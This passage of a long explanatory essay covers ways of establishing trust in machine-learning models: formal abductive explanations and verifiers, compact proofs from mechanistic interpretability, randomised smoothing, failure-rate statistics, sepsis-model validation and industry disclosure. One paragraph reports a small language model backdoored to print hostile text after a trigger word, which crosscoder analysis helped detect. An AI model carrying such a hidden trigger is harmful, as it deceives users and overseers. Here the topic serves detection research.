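Huang and Marques-Silva illustrate their definitions with a classifier that takes three numbers. It gives class 1 if x₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and class 0 otherwise. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), which is in class 1 because x₁ is within its range and 4x₁ = 4 exceeds x₂ + x₃ = 2 by a margin of 2. Distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the three numbers. They work through ε = 1, and other values of ε are easy to check by hand.

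With ε = 0.4, the most damaging change is to lower x₁, because each unit taken from x₁ reduces the margin by four, while each unit added to x₂ or x₃ reduces it by one. Lowering x₁ to 0.6 makes 4x₁ equal to 2.4, which is still more than 2, and keeps x₁ between 0 and 2. No permitted change alters the class, so the explanation is empty and the classifier is robust at this input.

With ε = 1, x₁ can fall to 0, which gives class 0, so the empty set no longer suffices. But if x₁ is fixed at 1, 4x₁ stays at 4, while x₂ + x₃ can rise only to 3. Fixing x₁ is therefore enough, and the explanation is {x₁}.

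With ε = 3, holding x₁ fixed is not enough either. Raising x₂ to 4 makes x₂ + x₃ equal to 5, which is more than 4, and raising x₃ does the same, so the explanation has to include all three features.

The classifier is robust at this input up to a distance of 0.5. Between 0.5 and 2, only x₁ has to stay fixed to keep the class the same. Beyond 2, changing any one of the three features can change the class. Older formal explanations set no limit on distance, so for this input they would list all three features and would not show that the class is most sensitive to x₁.

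### Freeing one feature at a time

To compute an explanation, Huang and Marques-Silva repeatedly call a verifier, a program that determines whether an adversarial example exists.

1. Hold every feature at its value in x.
2. Free one feature, and let the verifier search for an input within ε that gets a different class while the held features stay the same.
3. If such an input exists, hold the feature again. Otherwise leave it free.
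4. Continue with the next feature until each has had its turn.

In the example with ε = 1, freeing x₁ lets the verifier find (0, 1, 1), which changes the class, so x₁ goes back on the list. Freeing x₂ cannot change the class, because x₂ + x₃ then reaches at most 3, and the same holds when x₃ is also freed. After three calls, only x₁ remains on the list. A feature that goes back on the list cannot become superfluous later, because later steps only free more features and the input that changed the class is still allowed.

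The method works with any verifier that lets the user fix features at chosen values, reports only genuine adversarial examples, and never misses one that exists. In practice, verifiers often run out of time. Huang and Marques-Silva then treat the feature as if the verifier had found an adversarial example, and keep it fixed. The guarantee still holds, but the list may include unnecessary features. An ordinary attack program cannot replace the verifier, because failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. A list based on such a program would guarantee nothing.

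*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing every feature separately and freeing all those that pass saves time but is unsound, because two features can each be harmless alone but change the class together. This happens in the three-number classifier when distance means the largest single change and ε is 1.5. With x₁ held at 1, raising only x₂ to 2.5 gives a sum of 3.5, which doesn't change the class, and the same is true of x₃. Raising both gives 5, and the class changes.

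### Contrastive explanations

The counterpart of an abductive explanation is a contrastive explanation, which shows why the model did not choose another class. It is a set of features that can change the class when they vary within ε and all other features stay fixed. The set is minimal, meaning that removing any feature from it would make that change impossible. An abductive explanation is therefore evidence of robustness, while a contrastive explanation is evidence against it.

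Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. To keep the output unchanged, at least one feature from every contrastive set must be fixed, since a set left entirely free could change the class. The abductive explanations are exactly the selections that do this without any superfluous features. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that this duality, already known for explanations without a distance limit, also holds with one. The table shows the duality for the input (1, 1, 1).

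| How distance is measured | ε | Contrastive explanations | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes | 0.4 | None | The empty set |
| Sum of changes | 1 | {x₁} | {x₁} |
| Sum of changes | 3 | {x₁}, {x₂}, {x₃} | {x₁, x₂, x₃} |
| Largest single change | 1.5 | {x₁}, {x₂, x₃} | {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃} |

In the last row, x₁ can change the class alone, while x₂ and x₃ can do so only together. Holding x₁ and either of the other two is therefore enough to keep the class the same. Which explanation the algorithm finds depends on the order in which it frees the features. If it frees x₂ before x₃, the result is {x₁, x₃}. Somebody who saw only that result might conclude that x₂ does not matter, although it matters exactly as much as x₃. A program can use the duality to list all the explanations instead of stopping at one.

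### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Most verifiers work on networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026), a modern verifier first calculates the lowest possible margin between the score of the current class and that of its closest rival, over all permitted inputs at once. If this margin is above zero, no permitted input can change the class.

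If the figure is below zero, there may be an adversarial example, or the estimate may be too pessimistic. The verifier then picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and handles the two cases separately, which makes the estimate for each case more accurate. It continues until it has settled every case, found an adversarial example or run out of time. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every undecided ReLU, so 20 give about a million cases and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The verifier settles many cases early, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

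Before 2023, researchers could compute formal explanations for networks with about 20 ReLUs. Huang and Marques-Silva used a verifier called Marabou on 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. These networks have five inputs, so each explanation took five calls to Marabou, although they had to allow up to 80 minutes for a call.

Images are harder because they have hundreds or thousands of features. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of verifier calls by freeing half of the pixels at once and splitting the group in two whenever verification failed. This and a better order for the checks inside each call cut the time for handwritten digits by up to 90%. But the explanations with no superfluous pixels still came from networks with a few dozen ReLUs.

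In 2026 two groups handled much larger networks by accepting weaker results. *FAME* replaces the exact verifier with quick estimates of how much of the margin each pixel could use up. If the margin is 10 units and three pixels could use up 2, 3 and 7, the program frees the first two and holds the third. Because it adds up the estimates for all the freed pixels, it can free many at once without the error of testing them separately. But the estimates are too high, so it holds some pixels unnecessarily.

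Boumazouza and colleagues tried this on ResNet-2B, a network with five convolutional layers that sorts 1,024-pixel colour photographs into ten classes. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single pass of the estimation method freed only five or six pixels because the initial estimates were too loose. Repeating the calculation on a shrinking range of changes freed an average of 476 pixels, in about 32 minutes per picture. For the complete procedure, which adds a final round of checks, they report an average of only 241 over the whole data set and do not explain the drop. About half of each picture had to stay fixed on the first average, and about three quarters on the second.

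De Palma and colleagues worked with a digit-reading network of about 230,000 ReLUs. On average over only three pictures, the standard method took about four hours per picture and held 452 of the 784 pixels, all because the verifier ran out of time. They therefore put such pixels in a separate group of unknowns and let them vary during the later searches, which makes adversarial examples easier to find. This method took about 74 minutes per picture and held 457 pixels on average. The verifier found an actual change of class for 207 of these, and the other 249 or so were unknowns.

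| Work | Network | ReLUs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | Various small networks | About 20 | No superfluous features |
| Huang and Marques-Silva | Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 300 | No superfluous features unless the verifier runs out of time |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | Colour photographs, 1,024 pixels | A few thousand | Guaranteed, but with superfluous pixels |
| De Palma and colleagues | Handwritten digits, 784 pixels | About 230,000 | Guaranteed, with many pixels undecided |

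The largest of these networks also had an advantage, because its developers had trained it to be provably robust to changes of up to 0.2 in every pixel, on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white. De Palma and colleagues computed the explanations at 0.25, just beyond that range, which is a natural choice because an explanation is empty wherever the network is robust. But most networks in use have had no such training, and large language models have billions of weights, while this network has 17 million.

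If the 457 pixels on a list keep their values, no change of up to 0.25 in the rest will alter the digit the model predicts. The list proves this, which no saliency map can do. But it is a poor explanation for a person, because hardly anyone could say what these pixels have in common. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge the problem, citing the limited number of ideas that people can hold in mind at once. Wu and colleagues found a use that does not require reading the list. The number of pixels on it helps indicate whether the model's answer is wrong, or whether the picture is of a kind that is new to the model.

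### Proofs that start from understanding

A verifier needs access to a network's weights, but nobody has to understand what the weights do. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines whether understanding them makes a proof easier. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out from a network's weights which procedure it has learned. The paper also aims to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, which is a more general result than local robustness.

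Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, from different random starting points to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million such lists, few enough to run a model on every one. Doing so proves the model's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, and takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10¹⁸ lists, far too many to check this way.

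So the researchers studied how the models work. One part of a transformer sets how much attention, or weight, each number in the list gets. These models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. Another part copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their attention, so the model usually outputs the largest number. A number's position in the list makes almost no difference.

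Knowing how the model's parts fit together makes a much shorter proof possible. The proof only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. If the model is right on every such list that can be made from a list with more different numbers, it is also right on that list. This takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations, four million times fewer than running the model on every list. The result is weaker, however, because any list that the proof does not cover has to count as an error.

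Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simplified versions, such as one in which attention depends only on the size of a number. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies in all. The table gives the average accuracy they proved with some of these strategies.

| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
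| Use the full account of how the model works | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder arithmetic | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, and only the proofs differ. The last two strategies rely on the same understanding of the model and need about the same amount of computation. The better one separates the average of a quantity from its small variations before looking for the worst case, and this alone doubles the accuracy it can prove. A low proven accuracy can therefore come from clumsy mathematics as well as from poor understanding.

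Understanding a model does help in proving guarantees about it, though. With proofs of the same length, those of the 151 models that better fit the simplified account of attention tend to get higher guarantees. For the proof strategy with the clearest pattern, fit accounts for 41% of the variation in the guarantees. Gross and colleagues also found that shorter proofs left fewer aspects of the model unexplained. They treat both findings as suggestive, and the task is far simpler than those commercial models perform.

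If the pattern holds more widely, the strength of a proof could serve as a test of an explanation. Interpretability research needs such a test. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note that two teams studied networks trained on the same algebra task and reached plausible accounts that contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess several methods by criteria from the philosophy of science and call compact proofs promising. Their opinion is not entirely independent, since Jaburi had written out one of the proofs for Gross and colleagues. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) offers some further support, reporting that a later and more detailed account of networks for this kind of algebra task gave a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length.

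### Errors that add up

The main obstacle to proofs of this kind is what Gross and colleagues call structureless error, the part of a model's behaviour that looks like noise and fits no explanation. This part was small in their transformers, but a proof has to hold in the worst case, so unless we can show that the small errors cancel, we have to assume that they all add up in the same harmful direction. The error was minor when the researchers simplified the attention calculation as a whole, but when they simplified its components one by one, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

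The problem gets worse with depth. Suppose each layer of a network can at most double the error it receives and then adds up to 0.1 of its own. The worst-case error is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two, 0.7 after three and 102.3 after ten. The real error after ten layers might still be close to 0.1. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest one may have to settle for an argument about what typically happens, which would be weaker than a proof.

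People also had to devise each proof by hand for one model and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a second network trained to represent a model's activity across many layers as a combination of a few recurring features. In principle, a program could turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model by adding up the errors from layer to layer, as in the example above. One source of error is that features influence each other, so their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

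The researchers tested this on TinyStories-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. They trained crosscoders to keep features from mixing, so that a single feature would account for most of the input to each neuron. The strongest feature's average share rose from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. The errors were then small enough for a meaningful guarantee about some single layers, but not about the whole model. For now, the method is more useful for detecting possible problems. In a version of the model trained to print hostile text after a trigger word, the features interacted unusually strongly at the trigger, even though the crosscoder's training data did not include it.

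A proof about average accuracy does not cover every distribution shift. The copying mechanism in the number-picking transformers is less reliable for numbers below about seven. This hardly affects the average, because only about one list in 8,000 consists entirely of such small numbers. A user who works only with small numbers could see far more errors than the guarantee suggests. That user would need a new proof for such lists, which Gross and colleagues say their method can provide.

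### What is left for the domain expert

All these proofs depend on choices that a verifier cannot check. The first is the distance ε. Huang and Marques-Silva say only that it depends on how much an explanation should cover or how robust the model should be. Boumazouza and colleagues took their distances for digits and traffic signs from earlier work so that they could compare results. This is sensible in a study of algorithms, but it does not relate the distance to what happens to a traffic sign on the road.

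Suppose a hospital wants a proof that a pneumonia model is robust, and the model uses age in years and temperature in degrees Celsius. If distance is the sum of the changes and ε is 5, the permitted changes include raising a patient's age from 70 to 75 or their temperature from 37 to 42. A doctor would consider the first change minor and the second an emergency. Developers usually rescale the features so that their ranges are comparable, but somebody still has to decide how many years of age are equivalent to one degree of fever.

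There may be no right value of ε for the congestion camera. The tests on ResNet-2B allowed each colour value to change by less than 1% of its range. A proof at that distance would cover slight sensor noise but could not rule out that the camera relies on headlights, since the change from dusk to noon alters nearly every pixel by much more. If the city raised ε until it covered that change, the permitted pictures would also include ones with more or fewer cars, whose label should change. The traffic engineer wants a set of pictures that show the same traffic in different light, and no simple distance describes that set.

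Izza and Marques-Silva partly allow for this by letting the user add a condition that inputs must meet to count. The condition can exclude impossible inputs, which might otherwise make a sound model look fragile, but it can also exclude real ones. For example, Caruana's pneumonia data had no heart rates between 40 and 120, so a developer who limited the proof to heart rates found in that data would leave out nearly every healthy heart rate, an omission a doctor would notice at once.

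The choice of features matters too. The definitions allow a feature to be a part of the image that a radiologist would recognize, rather than a pixel. The lungs could be one feature and the letter that marks the patient's left or right side another. If ε were large enough to allow any letter, and the marker stayed free, the proof would show that no marker could change the diagnosis on that X-ray, whereas DeGrave and colleagues tested the marker's effect by swapping one for another. Such a proof would require a verifier that can handle changes this large in a full-sized medical network, and somebody would first have to suspect that the marker mattered.

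Finally, proving that an output will not change does not prove that it is correct. A model that classifies every patient as healthy is robust at every input and at any distance, and its explanations are all empty because no feature affects its output. The pneumonia models that rated asthmatics as low-risk could also have been proven locally robust, although acting on their predictions would have been dangerous.

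## Can a system be shown to be robust if nobody understands how it works?

Nusser's argument for transparency depends on the premise that testing a system cannot justify trusting it on untested inputs. If that premise is wrong, a city could buy a camera for a pedestrian crossing without learning how it works and still have good reason to believe it will cope with snow, even if nobody has tested it in snow.

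### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defended this kind of trust in computer simulations. A large simulation has far more steps than any human could inspect and confirm as correct. If a result deserved belief only after someone had checked every step, scientists would have to stop believing most of what their computers produce. Durán and Formanek concluded that the requirement is wrong.

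Under computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing an output if a reliable process produced it, even if they cannot see how that process works. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the process and includes checks of the software and its results, analysis of how stable the results are, a history of successful and failed uses, and the knowledge of the experts involved.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extended the idea to machine learning and compared an algorithm to a microscope. Scientists trust a microscope because its makers applied the laws of optics, its users have the right background knowledge, and other scientists can accept or reject the results. Durán therefore looks for three kinds of indicator: technical performance, a basis in established science and expertise, and scrutiny by the wider community through debate and replication.

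Durán therefore thinks a good test score is not enough to show that a system is reliable. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people, and it scored about 95%. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used only features such as the distance between a person's eyes.

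Domain experts have a different job here from the one Nusser gave them. The physicians and chemists who helped develop BenevolentAI, a system that searches for new uses of existing drugs, knew little about how its programmers had built key features. They could still advise, supervise and sometimes test. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want experts to check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify its performance, rather than rely on post hoc explanations. Their objection does not extend to inherently interpretable models.

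Durán admits that no single indicator guarantees reliability and that the theory does not yet explain how to weigh indicators that conflict. It would therefore give little help to a hospital whose new system has excellent test results but a poor record elsewhere. Some of the indicators also depend on transparency. Durán cites Caruana's pneumonia research as a case in which doctors had reason to distrust a statistically accurate system, but those doctors could object to the asthma pattern only because someone had shown them a readable rule.

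### The demand for reasons

Many people think it is wrong to act on an output without knowing the reasons for it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), an earlier version of Hatherley and colleagues' paper, calls this the "justification problem": clinicians who cannot understand how a system reached its recommendation are not justified in accepting it. Reliabilists reply that information about how well the system performs can justify accepting it. A doctor who knows that a model is usually right about young patients and often wrong about old ones has a reason to accept its output for a young patient and override it for an old one.

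That reply is less convincing from the patient's point of view. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) points out that medicine already accepts much that nobody can explain, but that patients increasingly want to make their own choices or share them with a doctor. In the tradition of Immanuel Kant, respecting people requires giving them reasons for how we treat them, and a black box arguably provides none that they could follow or evaluate. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's rejected loan applicants have the same complaint. It would still apply if the system never made a mistake, so it supports transparency without giving any reason to doubt the system's robustness.

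*Trust in AI* (2022), by contrast, argues that being able to run a model at will and observe its behaviour is both necessary and sufficient for trust, while interpretability is neither. But it grants that interpretability has practical advantages. Inspecting a model's internals can require much less data than testing, and it helps when nobody has fully specified what the system is supposed to do. The asthma rule is an example of the second advantage, since nobody had specified in advance that the model must not send asthmatics home.

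### Why average accuracy is not enough

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, accepts that a reliable model can justify a belief, but argues that we should trust it only if it gives us knowledge. Somebody who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at 8:14 has a true belief and a decent reason for it, but does not know the time. Statistics can fall short of knowledge in a similar way. If one company runs 80% of a city's buses, it probably owns the bus that caused a crash, but a court would want evidence about the crash itself. Likewise, a melanoma app that always reports no cancer is right about nearly everyone without examining anyone.

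According to Vandenburgh, these cases lack what philosophers call safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong. To apply this to a model, we ask whether its output would still be true in similar situations where the model would give the same output.

Suppose a model recognises COVID-19 but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for it. In a hospital that hardly ever sees SARS, its COVID-19 diagnoses are unlikely to be wrong. If SARS becomes common there, a doctor can no longer know from the model that a patient has COVID-19, even when the diagnosis is correct, because the model could easily have given the same result for a patient with SARS. Whether the same model provides knowledge therefore depends on how common SARS is among the patients, so high accuracy elsewhere does not show that it provides knowledge in this hospital.

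To be robust, a model has to withstand only the changes and attacks that are likely where people use it, not every conceivable attack. A hospital, for example, can prevent some attacks by restricting access to its image files.

Vandenburgh's argument supports robustness more strongly than transparency. One of the paper's examples is a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1, calculates x + 0.3xy, and answers "1" if the result is above 0.5. The result is 0 whenever x is 0 and at least 1 whenever x is 1, so the model is always right. But an explanation would correctly show that y influences the calculation, and an examiner might reject the model for that reason. Conversely, DeGrave and colleagues confirmed that their COVID-19 models were unsafe by altering X-rays and watching the output, which anyone with black-box access can do,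 although they had used saliency maps to decide what to alter.

Durán and Vandenburgh disagree less than it may seem. Durán calls an algorithm reliable only if it *would* usually be right over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up. This rules out a model that succeeds on its test data by luck. They still differ over whether being usually right is enough. A camera that fails whenever it snows may still usually be right, but it would put people crossing the road in a snowstorm at risk.

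### What a test without failures shows

Testing can at least give an exact limit on how often a system fails. Suppose the crossing camera has the same unknown chance p of missing each person, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it finds all of n people is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a perfect result is unlikely. Setting the expression to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A camera with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n trials.

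| Trials, all successful | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

A single miss in 3,000 trials would raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. The tester can calculate these limits without knowing how the camera works, but even a low limit can allow frequent misses. If 5,000 people use the crossing every day, a camera with a failure rate just under 0.1% would miss almost five of them daily. To lower the limit to about one person every 200 days, the tester would need three million trials without a miss.

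The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 pictures are 100 video frames of each of 30 people, they are much closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, because someone whose dark coat makes them hard to see is hard to see in every frame.

More importantly, the limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 people crossed in snow and the camera detected them all. Those 30 trials rule out only failure rates above 9.5% in snow. If half of all January crossings are in snow, the overall failure rate that month could be nearly 5%, about fifty times the limit the full test seemed to establish. If nobody crossed in snow during the test, the camera could miss everyone who crosses in snow without contradicting the result.

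The remedy is to test the camera on 3,000 people in snow, and again in fog and at dusk. The testers still don't need to understand the model, but somebody has to think of these conditions. A traffic engineer can list many of them without knowing how the model works, but nobody can be sure that the list is complete.

Selective reporting can also invalidate the calculation. Suppose a company builds twenty versions of the camera, each of which misses one person in a thousand, and tests each on 3,000 new people. Each version has a 5% chance of a perfect score, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one gets it. If the company publishes only that result, a reader who applies the 3/n rule will be much more confident than the evidence justifies that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

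A low failure rate offers little protection against an attacker, who can look for inputs that cause failures rather than choose them at random. Go programs that beat nearly every ordinary opponent have lost to players who sought out unusual positions.

### Randomised smoothing

One method gives a guarantee against attackers while treating the model as a black box. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) start with any classifier and build a second, "smoothed" classifier around it. For the congestion camera, it works as follows.

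1. Choose a noise level σ (sigma).
2. Make a copy of the camera picture and change every pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with spread σ. Do this many times, with new random amounts for each copy.
3. Give all the copies to the original model and count its answers. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common one.
4. From the counts, calculate a figure p that is almost certainly no higher than the true share of noisy copies that get this answer.
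5. If p is above one half, certify that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every picture within the distance R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about 2.33 for 99%. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding pixel values, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

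Suppose σ is 0.5 and the model answers "congested" for 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies. The true share is then at least 98.9% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.1. If only 80,000 copies had received that answer, the radius would be about 0.4. Cohen and colleagues note that a distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or each of 1,000 pixels by about 3% of the range.

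The guarantee works because a small change to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues calculated the most harm this shift could do to any model consistent with the counts. When an attacker moves the picture by a distance d, the share of copies labelled "congested" cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, the share is at least 90% when d is 0.5 and at least 61% when d is 1, and it stays above one half until d reaches the certified radius. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the counts alone.

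As Nusser worried, the original model can do almost anything between the points where someone has tested it. But averaging its answers over the noise produces a new system whose answer cannot flip so abruptly, so 100,000 trials around one picture establish something about infinitely many neighbouring pictures. For changes of this kind, premise 2 of the argument for transparency is false.

Because the method only counts answers, it works on networks that were far too large for the verifiers of the time. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table shows how often the smoothed classifier was right and how often it was both right and certified at each radius.

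| Radius | Right and certified | Right, with or without a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

More noise makes larger certified radii possible, but it hides more of the picture and makes the classifier less accurate. The original network has to classify noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them. A city could smooth a camera model it bought without asking the provider for anything, but if the model had not been trained on such noise, the certified radii would probably be small or the certificates missing.

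The guarantee is also statistical. With the settings used for ImageNet, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong and takes 110 seconds to compute. A quicker procedure gives an answer without a certificate, and abstains if no answer is clearly ahead. An attacker can make the system keep abstaining by finding a change that leaves two answers nearly tied. At the crossing, abstaining might be harmless if the lights then switch to a long red phase, though someone could use it to stop the traffic.

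Smoothing helps much less with changes in weather. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values. If brighter light raises each of them by a tenth of the range, the picture moves a distance of about 39, thirteen times the largest radius in the table. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later variants that certify regions of other shapes, and a series of negative results about the method. Somebody still has to decide which changes matter, as with formal explanations.

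### A sepsis alarm in new hospitals

External validation is the usual method for testing changes that nobody can express as a distance, such as moving a model to another hospital. The history of the Epic Sepsis Model shows both the value and the limits of this method. The model warns hospitals that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

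Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing, and they called this substantially worse than the performance Epic had reported. Jercich, summarising the study in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, wrote that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

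Epic and the University of Michigan defined sepsis differently, so their accuracy figures could differ without either having miscalculated. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic used billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The researcher regarded Epic's analysis as correct on its own terms but of little use to doctors. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

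Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites. In the independent tests, the new version scored 0.82 to 0.92, while the old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four systems.

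| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC, version 2 | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

These results support Epic's claim for the new version, and nobody had to look inside the model to obtain them. They also show that a single average would have hidden large differences between hospitals. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and to catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have to set its alert threshold at 14 and Emory at 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss more cases. Even with suitable thresholds, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within the next twelve hours.

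The good scores also leave out some patients. The model cannot make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis before one was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Doctors were also already seeing the new alerts, which may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. This would make the model look more accurate than it was.

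The sample for judging how far the results carry over to a fifth health system is four systems, not 227,091 visits. Even if all four counted as successes and had been chosen at random, which they were not, the exact formula behind the 3/n rule would allow a failure rate of up to 53% among health systems. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 successes in a row. Wong, Currey and colleagues accordingly advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients.

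Understanding why the results vary would reduce the need for such extensive testing. The researchers suspect that the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops on the ward. If they are right, a hospital could use its mix of patients to predict whether the model will do well there.

Transparency might also have exposed a weakness of the first version much earlier. That version was a form of logistic regression, a type of model people can read, but it was proprietary. One of its inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, which Wong, Currey and colleagues list as a possible reason for its poor results. A doctor who saw that input could have pointed out that hospitals give antibiotics when somebody already suspects an infection, so the alarm would partly repeat what the staff knew.

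### Tests that outsiders can see

A test can convince only people who know what it involved. To apply the 3/n rule to a company's claim, a buyer needs the number of trials and failures, the conditions, and some assurance that the company did not choose the best of twenty results. In the sepsis case, the buyer also had to know that Epic had counted cases by billing codes. Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for the company's results with version 2, which 731 hospitals were using by August 2025. So if the tests are good enough, a city or hospital does not have to inspect the system or have it explained, but it does need the company to disclose the details of the tests unless it runs them all itself.

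In the United States, the main public source of information about a medical device is the summary that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes when it authorises the product. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) recorded what each summary disclosed about the type of study, whether the developer used past records or followed new patients, and whether the summary gave error rates or effects on patients, such as survival. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, report that audits of the summaries have found gaps in the information on patients' demographics, model development and clinical validation. A hospital that treats mostly elderly people may therefore be unable to tell whether anyone tested a device on patients like its own.

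Evidence that devices help patients is rarer still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and reports that only three had been tested on patient outcomes. The researchers searched published studies and registered trials, so companies may have run other tests and kept them private. A private test may well have improved the device, but it gives doctors outside the company no reason to trust the device.

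Companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products, have become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may have come from stricter criteria for several questions and the addition of four companies (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). But some companies also stopped publishing information they used to share. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, no longer disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training.

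Most of the companies publish test results, but they leave out much of what a reader would need to judge them, such as enough detail about the method to repeat the test. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with its test questions. This omission undermines the statistics, because a model trained on a question and its answer may simply recall the answer. If 2,700 of 3,000 questions were in the training data, a perfect score might amount to only 300 real trials, and the limit on the failure rate for new questions would be 1% instead of 0.1%.

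IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A company gets credit for publishing its evaluations whether the results are good or bad, so IBM's higher score means only that outsiders have more to check, not that its models are more robust.

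## Does transparency itself depend on robustness?

Disclosure hardly depends on how robust the model is, because a published test result stays the same whatever the next patient's X-ray looks like. Explanations depend on robustness much more. A program computes each explanation from a particular input and trained model, and a small change in either can change the explanation while the output stays the same. Inspection is linked to robustness less directly, in that training a network to resist attacks changes the features an engineer can find inside it.

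### Same answer, different reasons

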